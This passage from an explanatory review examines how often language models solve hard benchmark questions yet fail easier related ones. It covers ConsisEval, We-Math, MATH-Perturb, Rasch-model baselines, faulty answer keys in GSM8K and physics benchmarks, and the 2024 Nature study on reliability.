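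The main weakness of We-Math is that models can guess the answers. All the questions are multiple choice, with 3.9 options on average, so a random guess is right about 26% of the time. The random guesser in the table solves 136 composite problems and then usually fails at least one of the parts. G-LLaVA-13B, with a loose rate of nearly 36%, solved only 28 more composites, so many of its successes may have been lucky guesses rather than the result of memorisation. Qiao and colleagues added an "uncertain" option to discourage guessing, but a model can still guess.

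The name "rote memorization" is stronger than the test can support. The researchers infer memorisation only from the combination of right and wrong answers, which could also result from guessing, from misreading the picture in one part, or from a method that skips one of the expert's steps.

Later work gives little information about how newer models would do. *We-Math 2.0* (Qiao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) repeats the claim that models solve complex problems but do poorly on the parts, but its main results for newer models include only an overall We-Math score. This gives full credit when a model solves a composite problem and all its parts, half credit when it solves all the parts but not the composite, and no credit otherwise. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 36.0, and a version with the researchers' additional training scored 48.4. The improvement could have come from fewer reversals or from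 solving more of the parts of composites that the model still failed. *MIRL* (2026), a paper on training models that process images, describes the benchmark and its four categories of result, so researchers have not abandoned the test.

*Classroom Final Exam* (2026), a newer benchmark of university-level science and mathematics problems, found the opposite problem by comparing model answers with the steps in instructors' solutions. Strong models often carried out individual steps correctly but failed to keep their intermediate results correct over a long derivation. Succeeding on the easier task and failing the harder one is unsurprising, and this result doesn't show how often the same models solve a whole problem but fail one of its parts.

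### Variants of competition problems

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used a third design in *MATH-Perturb*. They took 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a benchmark of American high-school competition problems, and had twelve PhD students write two variants of each. The students wrote a simple variant that the original method still solves, and a hard variant that looks almost the same but requires a different, more difficult method. They changed the text as little as possible and made sure the answer to each variant differed from the original.

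In one original problem, ten people sit around a table and three of them, chosen at random, give presentations. The task is to find the probability that the three sit next to each other, which is 1/12. The hard variant also requires the person who presents second to sit between the other two, which lowers the probability to 1/36.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether models would apply the familiar method where it no longer works. The models often did, and all 18 were less accurate on the hard variants than on the originals. An appendix also counts the problems on which a model solved the hard variant but failed both easier versions. The share ranged from 0.4% for OpenAI's o1-mini (one problem) to 9.0% for Claude 3 Opus (25 problems).

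These shares look small partly because they are out of all 279 problems, including the many with hard variants that the models failed. The last column below instead uses the number of hard variants solved as the denominator, as We-Math does with composite problems.

| Model | Hard variants solved | Both easier versions failed | Share of all problems | Share of hard variants solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
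| o1-mini | 219 | 1 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 110 | 16 | 5.7% | 14.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74 | 25 | 9.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28 | 7 | 2.5% | 25.0% |
| MetaMath-13B | 16 | 10 | 3.6% | 62.5% |

MetaMath-13B looks more consistent than GPT-4o by the first measure but far less consistent by the second. Of the 16 hard variants it solved, it failed both easier versions of 10 (62.5%). It has few such cases only because it solved so few hard variants, and that small number also makes the 62.5% rate very uncertain.

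The counts also leave out many reversals, because a model that solves the hard variant and the original but fails the simple variant is counted as normal. We-Math's loose rate is similar, since one success on an easier question is enough to keep a result from counting as a reversal.

Huang and colleagues inspected the cases by hand and attributed them to a "misalignment" between the models' abilities and the annotators' perception of difficulty, meaning that the problem people had labelled hard was sometimes easier for the model. This explanation is plausible, but they give no examples. They also marked only one answer to each version, so they could not tell chance reversals from systematic ones.

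The design makes their explanation hard to test because the variants need not form easy-hard pairs. The two table problems arguably do, since one way to get 1/36 is to multiply the original answer, 1/12, by the 1/3 chance that the person in the middle seat presents second. In general, though, the researchers required that the original method not work on the hard variant, so someone may solve the hard variant without using or even knowing that method.

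The results for Claude 3 Opus suggest that the link between the versions is fairly loose. It solved 32% of the hard variants when it had solved at least one of the easier versions, and 20% when it had failed both. It solved the hard variant but failed both easier versions in 25 cases, compared with about 33 expected if there were no link.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

Three of these tests included GPT-4 Turbo, though possibly in different releases (We-Math lists it as GPT-4V). Its results depend heavily on the test.

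| Test and failure counted | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| ConsisEval mathematics, easy question failed | Hard questions solved | 3.2% |
| We-Math, any part failed | Composites solved | 47.9% |
| We-Math, every part failed | Composites solved | 3.3% |
| MATH-Perturb, both easier versions failed | Hard variants solved | 15.6% |
| MATH-Perturb, both easier versions failed | All problems | 5.4% |

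The two We-Math rates come from the same answers, as do the two MATH-Perturb rates, so the rates within each set differ only because the answers are counted differently. DepthQA's results cannot go in the table because backward discrepancy combines how often gaps occur with how large they are, so a value of 0.044 does not mean that the model failed 4.4% of the simpler questions.

Using the same formula everywhere would not solve the problem, because the "easy" questions differ in difficulty. GPT-4 Turbo solved about 96% of ConsisEval's easy mathematics questions, but 57% of the original problems in MATH-Perturb and 55% of the simple variants. Lower accuracy on the easy questions raises all these rates, even if a model's easy and hard results are related in the same way.

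The format of the questions also affects the measured rate of reversals. A model can guess a correct answer far more easily in We-Math than in MATH-Perturb, where it has to produce the answer itself. If an easy question includes a picture, the model can also fail it by misreading the image. In parts of DepthQA and MATH-Perturb, the hard question does not really contain the easy one, so the rate includes failures that are not true easy-hard reversals.

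Comparisons between models on one set are safer, but these also depend on the choice of formula, as the MetaMath-13B example shows. Researchers could avoid this problem by publishing the number of cases for each combination of right and wrong answers. Tang and colleagues did this in 2020 for all eight combinations of a question and its two parts. Anyone can use their table to calculate the strict rate, the loose rate or the failure rate for each part.

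## How much of it could be chance or faulty answer keys?

Chance would produce some reversals even if every answer key were correct and no model had an odd weakness. Suppose a test-taker answers five questions, and the probability of success falls as they get harder, from 0.95 to 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. The six possible results without a reversal, the Guttman patterns, have a combined probability of only 0.66, so in about one test in three the test-taker gets a harder question right and an easier one wrong.

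Psychologists call a correct answer to a harder question paired with a wrong answer to an easier one a Guttman error. *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model* lists the number of these errors as a common person-fit statistic. The number is suspicious only if it is higher than expected from a test-taker who is more likely to get easier questions right, so researchers need a baseline.

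### The Rasch model

The simplest baseline is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, both on the same scale, and success depends only on the difference between them:

success probability = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

Here exp(*x*) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. Under this formula, the odds of success (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure) are exp(ability − difficulty).

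Many people who report benchmark scores assume the Rasch model without knowing it. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that a language model's results must follow the Rasch model if its average score contains everything the results reveal about its ability, and if its answers to different questions are independent once its ability is fixed. The main step is to show that if only the score matters, the ratio between the probabilities of any two sets of results with the same score must be the same for weak and strong language models.

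An easy-hard pair is the smallest case, since there are two ways to get exactly one question right. With *a* and *b* again as the success probabilities on the easy and hard questions, the ratio of reversals to the opposite result is:

*b*(1 − *a*) ÷ *a*(1 − *b*) = odds on the hard question ÷ odds on the easy question

When a language model gets exactly one of two questions right, the odds under the Rasch model that it was the harder one are exp(ability − hard difficulty) ÷ exp(ability − easy difficulty). The ability cancels, leaving exp(−gap), where the gap is the difference between the two difficulties. A strong model gets exactly one of the two right less often than a middling one, but when it does, a reversal is just as likely.

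### Three models with the same gap

The table shows three invented language models that follow the Rasch model exactly and attempt pairs of questions whose difficulties differ by 1.35. For each language model, the odds of success are 3.86 times as high on the easy question as on the hard one.

| Model | Hard (*b*) | Easy (*a*) | Reversal rate | Only easy one right | CS | Reversal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
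| Weak | 0.10 | 0.30 | 7% | 27% | 0.30 | 21% |
| Middling | 0.70 | 0.90 | 7% | 27% | 0.90 | 21% |
| Strong | 0.90 | 0.972 | 2.5% | 9.7% | 0.972 | 21% |

The reversal rate is the share of all pairs on which the model gets only the hard question right, or *b*(1 − *a*). CS is calculated only from the pairs whose hard question the model solved. Because the pairs here are identical and the attempts are independent, CS equals *a*. The reversal share is the number of reversals divided by the number of pairs on which the model gets exactly one question right. For the weak model, that is 7 ÷ (7 + 27), or 21%.

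CS more than triples from the weak model to the strong one, even though all three models are equally orderly. So a rise in CS does not show that a model has become more orderly.

The reversal rate can also mislead because it doesn't consistently rise or fall as models improve. The weak and middling models both have a rate of 7%, the first because it rarely solves the hard question and the second because it rarely fails the easy one. As a model improves from weak to middling, its rate would rise to a peak of about 11%, when its ability is halfway between the two difficulties, and then fall back to 7%.

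The reversal share depends only on the gap in difficulty between the two questions. It is 50% when they are equally difficult and falls as the gap widens. A share clearly above 50% on one pair is a sign of systematic reversals.

This only works reliably if all the pairs have the same gap in difficulty. Suppose one pair has difficulties of 0 and 0.5, another has difficulties of 2 and 5, and two models follow the Rasch model exactly. Across both pairs, a model with an ability of 0 has a reversal share of 31%, while a model with an ability of 4 has a share of 7%. The stronger model rarely fails either question in the first pair, so most of its mixed results come from the second pair, where the wide gap makes reversals rare. Researchers comparing reversal shares between models should therefore use pairs with similar gaps or compare the models pair by pair.

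### Where the baseline is too simple

Real language models do not follow the Rasch model exactly. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares the Rasch model with one that also gives each question its own "discrimination", meaning how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. The second model fitted better on all 53 subsets of the data. That alone is weak evidence against the Rasch model, because the second model includes it as a special case and so can always fit at least as well.

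Still, unequal discrimination would matter a great deal for reversals. Suppose an easy question has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 0.5, and its hard partner has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2. To get the odds, we now multiply the difference between ability and difficulty by the discrimination before applying exp. A model with an ability of 0 solves the easy question 50% of the time and the hard one 12% of the time. A model with an ability of 3 solves them 82% and 98% of the time, so only the stronger model has systematic reversals on this pair. An easy question that strong models keep missing may reveal a real weak spot, or it may be faulty.

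A single ability score also leaves out differences between models that are equally good on average. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) analyses 1,348 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Two versions of Llama-3-70B, OpenBuddy and Smaug, scored 64.97% and 64.85% but differed in which questions they got right. Some of the differences between models arose because some models did better when a particular option, such as A, was correct. Such a model could fail an easy question because of where the correct option was listed. But the models still had distinct patterns of success and failure after the analysis allowed for this tendency.

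### Separating chance from systematic reversals

Unlike a person, a language model can answer the same question again with no memory of its first attempt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses this to separate two kinds of noise in test results. Prediction noise arises because a model gives different answers to the same question, and data noise arises because a test includes only a sample of the possible questions. Averaging many answers to each question removes prediction noise but not data noise.

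Chance reversals come from prediction noise, so they fade with more attempts, while systematic ones remain. Wang found that prediction noise was usually the larger of the two kinds of noise when comparing two models on the same questions. On HumanEval, the source of ConsisEval's easy programming tasks, a typical pair of models must differ by about 8 percentage points for the difference to show with one attempt per question. When results are averaged over several attempts, 2 to 4 points are enough. Fixing the software's random seed can't replace averaging, because it only makes the software repeat the same random choices, and the result is still a single draw.

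The number of attempts needed depends mainly on how close the two success probabilities are. A standard approximation for the number of attempts at each question is:

*n* = 7.84 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] ÷ (*a* − *b*)²

The 7.84 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The model does worse on the easy question in the examples below, so the reversals are systematic.

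| Easy (*a*) | Hard (*b*) | Attempts at each question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.80 | about 12 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | about 70 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | about 430 |
| 0.98 | 0.99 | about 2,300 |

ConsisEval makes at most 20 attempts per question, which is enough to reliably detect a systematic reversal only if the success probabilities on the easy and hard questions are about 30 to 40 percentage points apart. Strong models solve most easy and hard questions nearly every time, so the remaining differences are often among those that take the most attempts to detect.

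Testing many pairs also produces some false reversals by chance. If a model had equal success probabilities on both questions in each of 298 pairs, a test with a 5% error rate would still label about seven pairs as systematic reversals. Researchers can guard against this by retesting only the suspicious pairs with fresh attempts and ignoring the first results, which tend to exaggerate the reversals because they were used to select the pairs.

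A check that takes much less compute is to repeat each failed easy question once. This can distinguish a model with a 0.9 chance of answering each easy question correctly from one that always fails the same tenth of them, even if both have the same CS. On the second attempt, the first model will fail only about a tenth of the questions it failed before, while the second will fail all of them. The check shows how much of the failure recurs, but it doesn't prove that any particular reversal is systematic, since that also depends on the hard question.

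Detecting very rare outcomes takes a huge number of attempts. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) notes that with *n* attempts, a success probability below 1/*n* will probably look like zero. The study therefore collected at least 16,384 answers per problem from each model. Likewise, if a model fails an easy question 1% of the time, 20 attempts will show no failure in 82% of cases.

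### What a faulty answer key does

Repeated attempts do not reveal a faulty answer key. If the stored answer to an easy question is wrong, a capable model will answer correctly and be marked wrong on every attempt. Its measured success probability will be zero, and the result will look like an extreme systematic reversal.

If a fraction *e* of the easy questions have faulty keys, a model that never makes a mistake gets credit for every hard question but only a fraction 1 − *e* of the easy ones, so its CS is 1 − *e*. For example, if 5% of the easy keys are wrong, the model scores 0.95.

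Faults in the hard keys don't change this ceiling if they are unrelated to faults in the easy keys, because they remove the same proportion of pairs from the numerator and denominator of CS. But researchers often build a hard question from an easy one, so the same flaw may affect both. When it does, CS excludes the pair because the model gets no credit for the hard question, and this raises the ceiling above 1 − *e*.

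Ability affects the reversal share less than it affects the other two measures, but faulty answer keys can distort the share badly. If 2% of the easy keys are wrong, the reversal share stays at 21% for the weak model in the earlier table but rises to 24% for the middling one and 31% for the strong one. The strong model makes so few real errors on easy questions that a few false ones raise its share noticeably. If only easy questions have faulty keys, a perfect model's reversal share is 100%.

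### Cleaning GSM8K and other benchmarks

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked fifteen older benchmarks that strong models had almost solved for errors. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected the stored answer if only that was wrong, and removed the question if it was ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete.

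In one arithmetic problem, someone has 14 bags with the same number of cookies in each, and the question is how many bags there are. The stored answer was 2. In a GSM8K problem, a farm has ten stalls at the start, but a later sentence refers to "the twenty stalls", so the question has no clear answer.

The researchers removed 26 of the 300 problems in the GSM8K sample and corrected the answer to another, so 9% were faulty, although the paper's introduction gives 5%. Truong and colleagues used a later and larger cleaning of the same benchmark and counted 88 invalid questions out of 997, also about 9%.

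Most of these faults did not add to a model's errors. The average number of errors per model fell from 10.1 on the original sample to 5.2 on the cleaned one, so the 27 faulty questions accounted for only about five errors per model. Models can often answer a muddled question as its writer intended. The *e* in the CS ceiling should therefore be about 1.6% (4.9 ÷ 300) rather than 9%, which puts the ceiling at about 98%.

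Faulty keys could explain about half of the 3% of easy questions that the best models of 2024 failed after solving the hard partner, if the GSM8K questions that Yang and colleagues used in ConsisEval have the same rate of harmful faults. The estimate is rough because ConsisEval uses only three-step problems, which may have a different rate of faults. It may also be too high, because a model can make a real mistake on a badly worded question, and removing the question counts that mistake as the benchmark's fault.

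The proportion varied so much between benchmarks that no single correction would suit them all.

| Benchmark | Errors per model, original | Errors per model, cleaned | Due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic stories) | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

The errors that remain after cleaning are the best evidence here that models do fail easy questions. All 24 models, which were among the best available in January 2025, made at least one error on the 274 cleaned GSM8K problems. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini made one each, and Mistral Small made 19. The researchers checked every error by hand. GSM8K doesn't pair easy problems with harder ones, so these failures are not necessarily reversals, which also require the model to solve the harder problem.

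Each model answered each question only once, so the error counts do not show which failures would recur. To find out, Vendrow and colleagues wrote new questions resembling two of the failures. When a question asked which of two events happened second, three models chose the first event more than 85% of the time, which is too often to be bad luck. One of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro, correctly worked out the order and then gave the wrong event as its answer.

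The other failure was less consistent. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet calculated that 4,422 pupils would fill exactly 737 six-seat buses, then rounded up to 738. It made this error 20% of the time when the correct answer was a prime number. The weakness is real and repeatable, but if a question like this were the easier one in a pair, its reversals would count as systematic only if the model solved the harder one more than about 80% of the time.

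The researchers did not examine questions on which every model's answer matched the key, so some flawed questions surely remain in the cleaned sets, though these did not lower the tested models' scores. Some of the cleaned sets are also small enough that a model could get a perfect score by chance. A model with a true error rate of 3% would answer 100 questions without an error about one time in 20.

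### Finding faulty keys in the results

Inspecting questions by hand is slow, so several groups have looked for statistical signs of a faulty answer key instead. Under the Rasch model, language models that do well on one question tend to do well on every other question. A question's key is therefore suspect if the models that get it "right" are the ones with low overall scores. Truong and colleagues applied this idea to nine benchmarks, and up to 84% of the flagged questions had clear flaws.

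They also report that cleaning GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third from the bottom to second from the top among the models compared. When most models are close to a perfect score, a few faulty questions can determine their order.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, tested the same idea on 20,986 questions and 114 models. They checked whether each question's results better fitted a curve in which stronger models agree with the key more often or one in which they agree less often. Of the 200 questions that fitted the second curve best, 95% had wrong keys. GPT-5.4 decided which keys were wrong by comparing the judgements of several strong models, so this figure depends on the models judging correctly.

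They also found that errors in GSM8K had passed unchanged into later benchmarks, sometimes into many variants of the same question. Anyone who builds easy-hard pairs from existing questions risks copying errors in the same way.

A model can score higher because of faulty keys if it has learned them. One reward model, a model trained to score other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the wrong keys that Land and Bikel detected, compared with 38% for similar models. They suggest that it had seen the benchmark data in training or that its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark. A CS clearly above the 1 − *e* ceiling would be suspicious for the same reason.

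These methods are risky in a study of reversals because they treat the pattern under study as a sign of error. If strong models share a real weakness on an easy question, weaker models may do better on it, and the statistics will flag the question as faulty. Automatically deleting all flagged questions could remove systematic reversals along with the bad answer keys. Truong and colleagues avoid this by having experts check the flagged questions. Even in their best case, about one in six flagged questions had no clear flaw.

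### Regrading physics benchmarks

Faulty keys are also common on much harder questions. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) reported a check of six physics benchmarks by professors and graduate researchers. For each case, the physicists decided whether the question or its stored answer was defective, the grading program had rejected a correct answer, or the model had made a mistake.

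Of 308 cases, they attributed 194 (63%) to the benchmark, 95 (31%) to the grader and only 19 (6%) to the model. Some of the grader errors were trivial. One grading program gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the stored answer was the equivalent √6*P*/18.

The 63% combines two kinds of count, and the model was rarely at fault in either. On two of the benchmarks, the physicists examined every question in their sample and counted its flaws whether or not a grader had rejected the model's answer. They could not count grader errors there. The other four benchmarks contributed 250 rejections of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, of which 57% were due to the benchmark, 38% to the grader and 5% to the model.

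On two of these four benchmarks, HLE-Physics and PHYBench, the physicists looked only at questions on which a grader had rejected all five of the model's answers. The model was at fault on just 11 of these 154 questions (7%). Repeating the attempts had removed many of the chance failures and left mainly faulty questions and graders, so a researcher who finds a seemingly systematic reversal should check the answer key before looking for a weakness in the model.

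Because of the same selection, the 63% does not apply to ordinary reversals from a single attempt, many of which are bad luck. Advanced physics questions are also harder to write and mark than school arithmetic, so GSM8K is a better guide to the answer keys of easy questions. If physics questions like these formed the hard half of a pair, their faults would mostly hide reversals, because a reversal is counted only when the model gets credit for the hard question.

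The physicists' judgements were also uncertain. They could see the model's answer and a preliminary review written by an AI, which may have influenced them. Two reviewers examined 196 of the 250 rejected answers and disagreed on 56, which a third reviewer settled. But in 34 of those disagreements, one reviewer found a benchmark error and the other a grader error, so both agreed that the model was not at fault.

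Some failures remained after all this checking. With corrected materials, GPT-5.6-Sol still got fewer than two out of four attempts right on 45 questions across the six benchmarks. One of these questions required adding three numbers from a particle physics calculation. On all four attempts, the model correctly found 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals (1/48 + 1/16 + 1/128) instead.

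## Do stronger models produce fewer reversals?

Stronger models fail fewer easy questions, which reduces reversals, but they also create new ones by solving more hard questions. The overall change depends on which effect is larger and on how researchers count reversals.

### Three measures from the same answers

Yang and colleagues published each model's accuracy and CS on ConsisEval, but not its reversal rate or reversal share, so the last two columns below are new calculations from their figures.

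| Subject | Model | Hard solved | Easy solved | CS | Reversal rate | Reversal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama-2-7B | 4.7% | 34.3% | 57.9 | 2.0% | 6% |
| Mathematics | Llama-3-8B | 38.3% | 77.8% | 87.4 | 4.8% | 10% |
| Mathematics | GPT-4 Turbo | 92.8% | 96.2% | 96.8 | 3.0% | 32% |
| Code | Llama-2-7B | 10.2% | 14.9% | 63.1 | 3.8% | 31% |
| Code | Llama-3-8B | 41.7% | 53.6% | 71.4 | 11.9% | 33% |
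| Code | GPT-4 Turbo | 80.8% | 85.5% | 88.1 | 9.6% | 40% |

In mathematics, for example, GPT-4 Turbo solved 92.8% of the hard questions. Its CS of 96.8 means that it failed the easy partner in 3.2% of those cases, so its reversal rate is 0.928 × 0.032 = 0.030, or 3.0% of all pairs. It solved both questions in 0.928 × 0.968 = 0.898, or 89.8% of pairs. It solved 96.2% of the easy questions in total, so it solved only the easy one in 0.962 − 0.898 = 0.064, or 6.4% of pairs. The reversal share is 0.030 ÷ (0.030 + 0.064), or 32%.

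The three measures rank the models differently. GPT-4 Turbo is the most consistent by CS in both subjects. Llama-2-7B has the lowest reversal rate of the three, though only because it solves so few hard questions, and Llama-3-8B has the highest. Llama-2-7B also has the lowest reversal share, and GPT-4 Turbo has the highest.

The same thing happens in mathematics across all 19 models. The reversal rate is between 2% and 5% for the nine models that solved less than a quarter of the hard questions. It peaks at 6.1% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which solved about two-thirds of them, and is between 2.5% and 4.8% for the five models that solved more than three-quarters. The reversal share is 5% to 11% in the weakest group and 13% to 35% in the strongest. The share rises much less clearly in code, where Baichuan2-7B, one of the weakest models, has a share of 37%.

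People may associate reversals with strong models because, although these models fail few easy questions, most of those failures are reversals. When Llama-2-7B failed an easy mathematics question, it solved the hard partner only 3% of the time, compared with 22% for Llama-3-8B and 78% for GPT-4 Turbo. A weak model's failures on easy questions are unremarkable because it would usually fail the hard version too.

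DepthQA's results look more favourable to strong models, since average backward discrepancy fell by about two-thirds from the weakest model to the strongest. But that average counts only cases where the model did well on the harder questions, so, like CS, it improves when a model just gets better at the easier ones.

### Why the reversal share rises

The share of pairs on which a model solves only the easy question equals its reversal rate plus the difference between its easy and hard accuracy. In mathematics, that difference is 29.6 percentage points for Llama-2-7B and 3.4 for GPT-4 Turbo. The two models have nearly the same reversal rate, but Llama-2-7B solves only the easy question on 31.6% of pairs, compared with 6.4% for GPT-4 Turbo.

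The rising share mostly reflects progress on the hard questions. Llama-2-7B nearly always fails on the extra steps in a hard question, while GPT-4 Turbo rarely does. Many of GPT-4 Turbo's errors, such as misreading a word or using the wrong number, could happen on either question. If all its errors were like this and equally common on both questions, the share would be 50%. Claude 3 Opus comes close in code, at 46%. It solved 81.1% of the easy programming tasks and 79.0% of the hard ones, so the added requirements made little difference.

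A share of 32% therefore means that GPT-4 Turbo still does better on easier questions on average. Some pairs could have systematic reversals, but an average below 50% can't show how many.

The rise is still larger than the simplest baseline, the Rasch model, predicts. Under that model the share stays constant when every pair has the same gap in difficulty, but the gaps in ConsisEval vary. Yang and colleagues note that it was almost impossible to make every hard question harder by the same amount, so strong and weak models may get their mixed results on pairs with different gaps.

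Faulty answer keys also raise the share, especially for strong models. If they account for about half of GPT-4 Turbo's mathematics reversals, as the GSM8K estimate suggests, its true share is about 19%, not 32%. That is still three times Llama-2-7B's share.

The estimates also support a rise in mathematics but are too coarse to give its size precisely. GPT-4 Turbo had reversals in about nine of the 298 mathematics pairs and the opposite result in 19, so three fewer reversals would lower its share to 24%. It also had only three attempts at most questions, while the two Llama models in the table had 20.

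### Gains on hard questions and errors on easy ones

The best-known study of this issue, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), reached a more pessimistic conclusion than CS suggests. It tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from BLOOM, an open project run by a large group of scientists. Some were "raw" models, trained only to continue text, and others were "shaped-up" models, trained further to follow instructions, often with human feedback.

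The models attempted five kinds of task.

| Task | What the model must do | Measure of difficulty | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | Number of carries | 3,142 |
| Anagrams | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters | 1,570 |
| Geography | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | How little known the given city is | 2,341 |
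| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | Human judgements | 1,544 |
| Transformations | Edit or reformat information, such as an agenda | Length of the texts and amount of change | 730 |

To make the tasks comparable, the researchers asked people how hard they expected sample questions to be. They then converted each measure of difficulty to a score from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18, adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35, and unscrambling a 16-letter word scores 97.

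The researchers asked each model every question in 15 wordings, taken from or based on real sources such as textbooks and exams, and collected about 4.2 million answers. They set the temperature to zero, so repeating a question in the same words would have added little. Varying the wording shows whether a model still fails when the question is phrased differently.

Accuracy fell as difficulty rose for nearly every model and task, so people's expectations helped predict where models would fail. Even on the easiest group of questions, though, no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy in any task, after adjusting the science scores for guessing. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones except in science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

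This pattern makes reversals more common even if a model doesn't get worse at anything. Suppose a model fails 10% of easy questions and solves 5% of hard ones. If the two results are independent, it will solve the hard question and fail the easy one in 0.5% of pairs with one of each. If a newer model solves 60% of the hard questions and still fails 10% of the easy ones, that rises to 6%. The newer model is more useful, but users will far more often see it solve a hard question and be disappointed when it fails an easy one.

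Zhou and colleagues also measured "difficulty concordance", which is how closely a model's results match a Guttman pattern, where the model solves everything up to some level of difficulty and nothing beyond it. The shaped-up models had lower concordance than the raw ones, although they answered more questions correctly.

The study doesn't measure reversals in the strict sense, because its questions don't form easy-hard pairs. For example, knowing the cities around Toronto doesn't help with the towns around Altea in Spain. Addition comes closest, since long sums repeat the same column-by-column procedure as short ones. Models failed some questions that people find easy and solved some that people find very hard. But the results don't show that a model was more likely to solve the harder question in any given pair, and accuracy generally fell as difficulty rose, which suggests that it usually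 wasn't.

Some wordings departed from the usual pattern, producing fewer errors than average on hard questions but more on easy ones. A user who chooses a wording because it works well on hard questions could therefore cause some of the failures on easy ones.

### Wrong answers in place of no answer

Most tests count an answer as right or wrong, but Zhou and colleagues added a third category, "avoidant", for responses that did not answer the question. Early GPT-3 models often gave avoidant responses. GPT-4 almost never did, but wrong answers had replaced many of them. Avoidance also rarely increased with difficulty, even though models were more likely to get harder questions wrong.

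Many of the older models' avoidant responses were irrelevant text rather than refusals, so their high avoidance did not always reflect prudence. The shaped-up models more often explained that they did not know, which Zhou and colleagues consider an improvement, but this increase did not offset the overall drop in avoidance.

The change doesn't affect the reversal rate, since avoidance and a wrong answer both count as failing the easy question, but it does affect whether anyone notices the failure. In a separate experiment, participants judged whether model responses were correct, incorrect or avoidant, or chose "unsure". Easy additions and anagrams across a wider range of difficulty, which take little effort to check, were the only questions on which they seldom mistook wrong answers for right ones. Failures on other easy questions can therefore do more harm, because people are less likely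 to catch them. Most of the participants were not experts, so specialists might do better in their own fields.

### How far the criticisms go

The models were old by the time the study appeared. Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) collected reactions from Spanish academics. Pablo Haya Coll, of the Autonomous University of Madrid, pointed out that *Nature* had received the paper in June 2023 and published it more than a year later. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, of the Open University of Catalonia, thought the biggest limitation was probably the absence of OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released two weeks before the paper. Kaltenbrunner also objected that anagrams, additions and geography are particularly difficult for language models and that few people use models for them.

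Haya tried some of the paper's example questions on o1-preview, an early version of o1, and saw a significant improvement on those that GPT-4 had failed. The test was informal, and any other model is most likely to look better than GPT-4 on questions that GPT-4 failed.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues responded to the gap with examples from four newer models: o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. For each model, they give two cases where it answered a very hard question correctly but failed a much easier one of the same kind. For example, o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy", which has one m too many, instead of "yummy". Llama 3.1 405B also solved a very hard anagram and failed on "myyum".

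These examples show that such failures still occurred in reasoning models, but not how often, because the researchers picked them to illustrate the problem. The examples are compatible with Haya's test, since someone looking for striking failures can find eight even in a model that has improved greatly.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, explains part of why models look erratic. It replaces the single scale of difficulty with 18 scales, covering demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a field and the amount of work a question requires. A language model rated 16,108 questions on each scale, and the researchers tested 15 models, including o1. With these ratings, they could predict much better whether a model would get a particular question right, even on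 unfamiliar benchmarks.

A question can therefore be easy in one way and hard in another. A model that can handle a demand of 4 for reasoning but only 2 for knowledge may solve a difficult logic puzzle and fail a simple question about an obscure fact, without being inconsistent. The scale for amount of work matters too, because ten simple additions that must all be correct are harder to get right than one, even though no single addition is harder.

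This can explain some of the contrasts in the *Nature* study, but not reversals on easy-hard pairs, where the hard question requires everything the easy one does.

### Unusual patterns in medical exams

Person-fit statistics are another way to test whether stronger models produce fewer reversals. In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied one to 71 models' answers to multiple-choice medical questions. They started with 100 questions in each of 11 topics and kept the 645 that seemed to measure a common ability within their topic.

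Unusual patterns were most common among weak models, though they occurred at every level of ability. The weak models' oddest patterns tended to include several correct answers to questions that fewer than a fifth of all models solved.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity to question format. Guessing could also explain much of it. A weak model that guesses will sometimes answer a very hard question correctly, and their statistical model doesn't account for guessing. Strong models guess less often, so they appear to produce fewer reversals for a reason that has little to do with how they handle easier questions.

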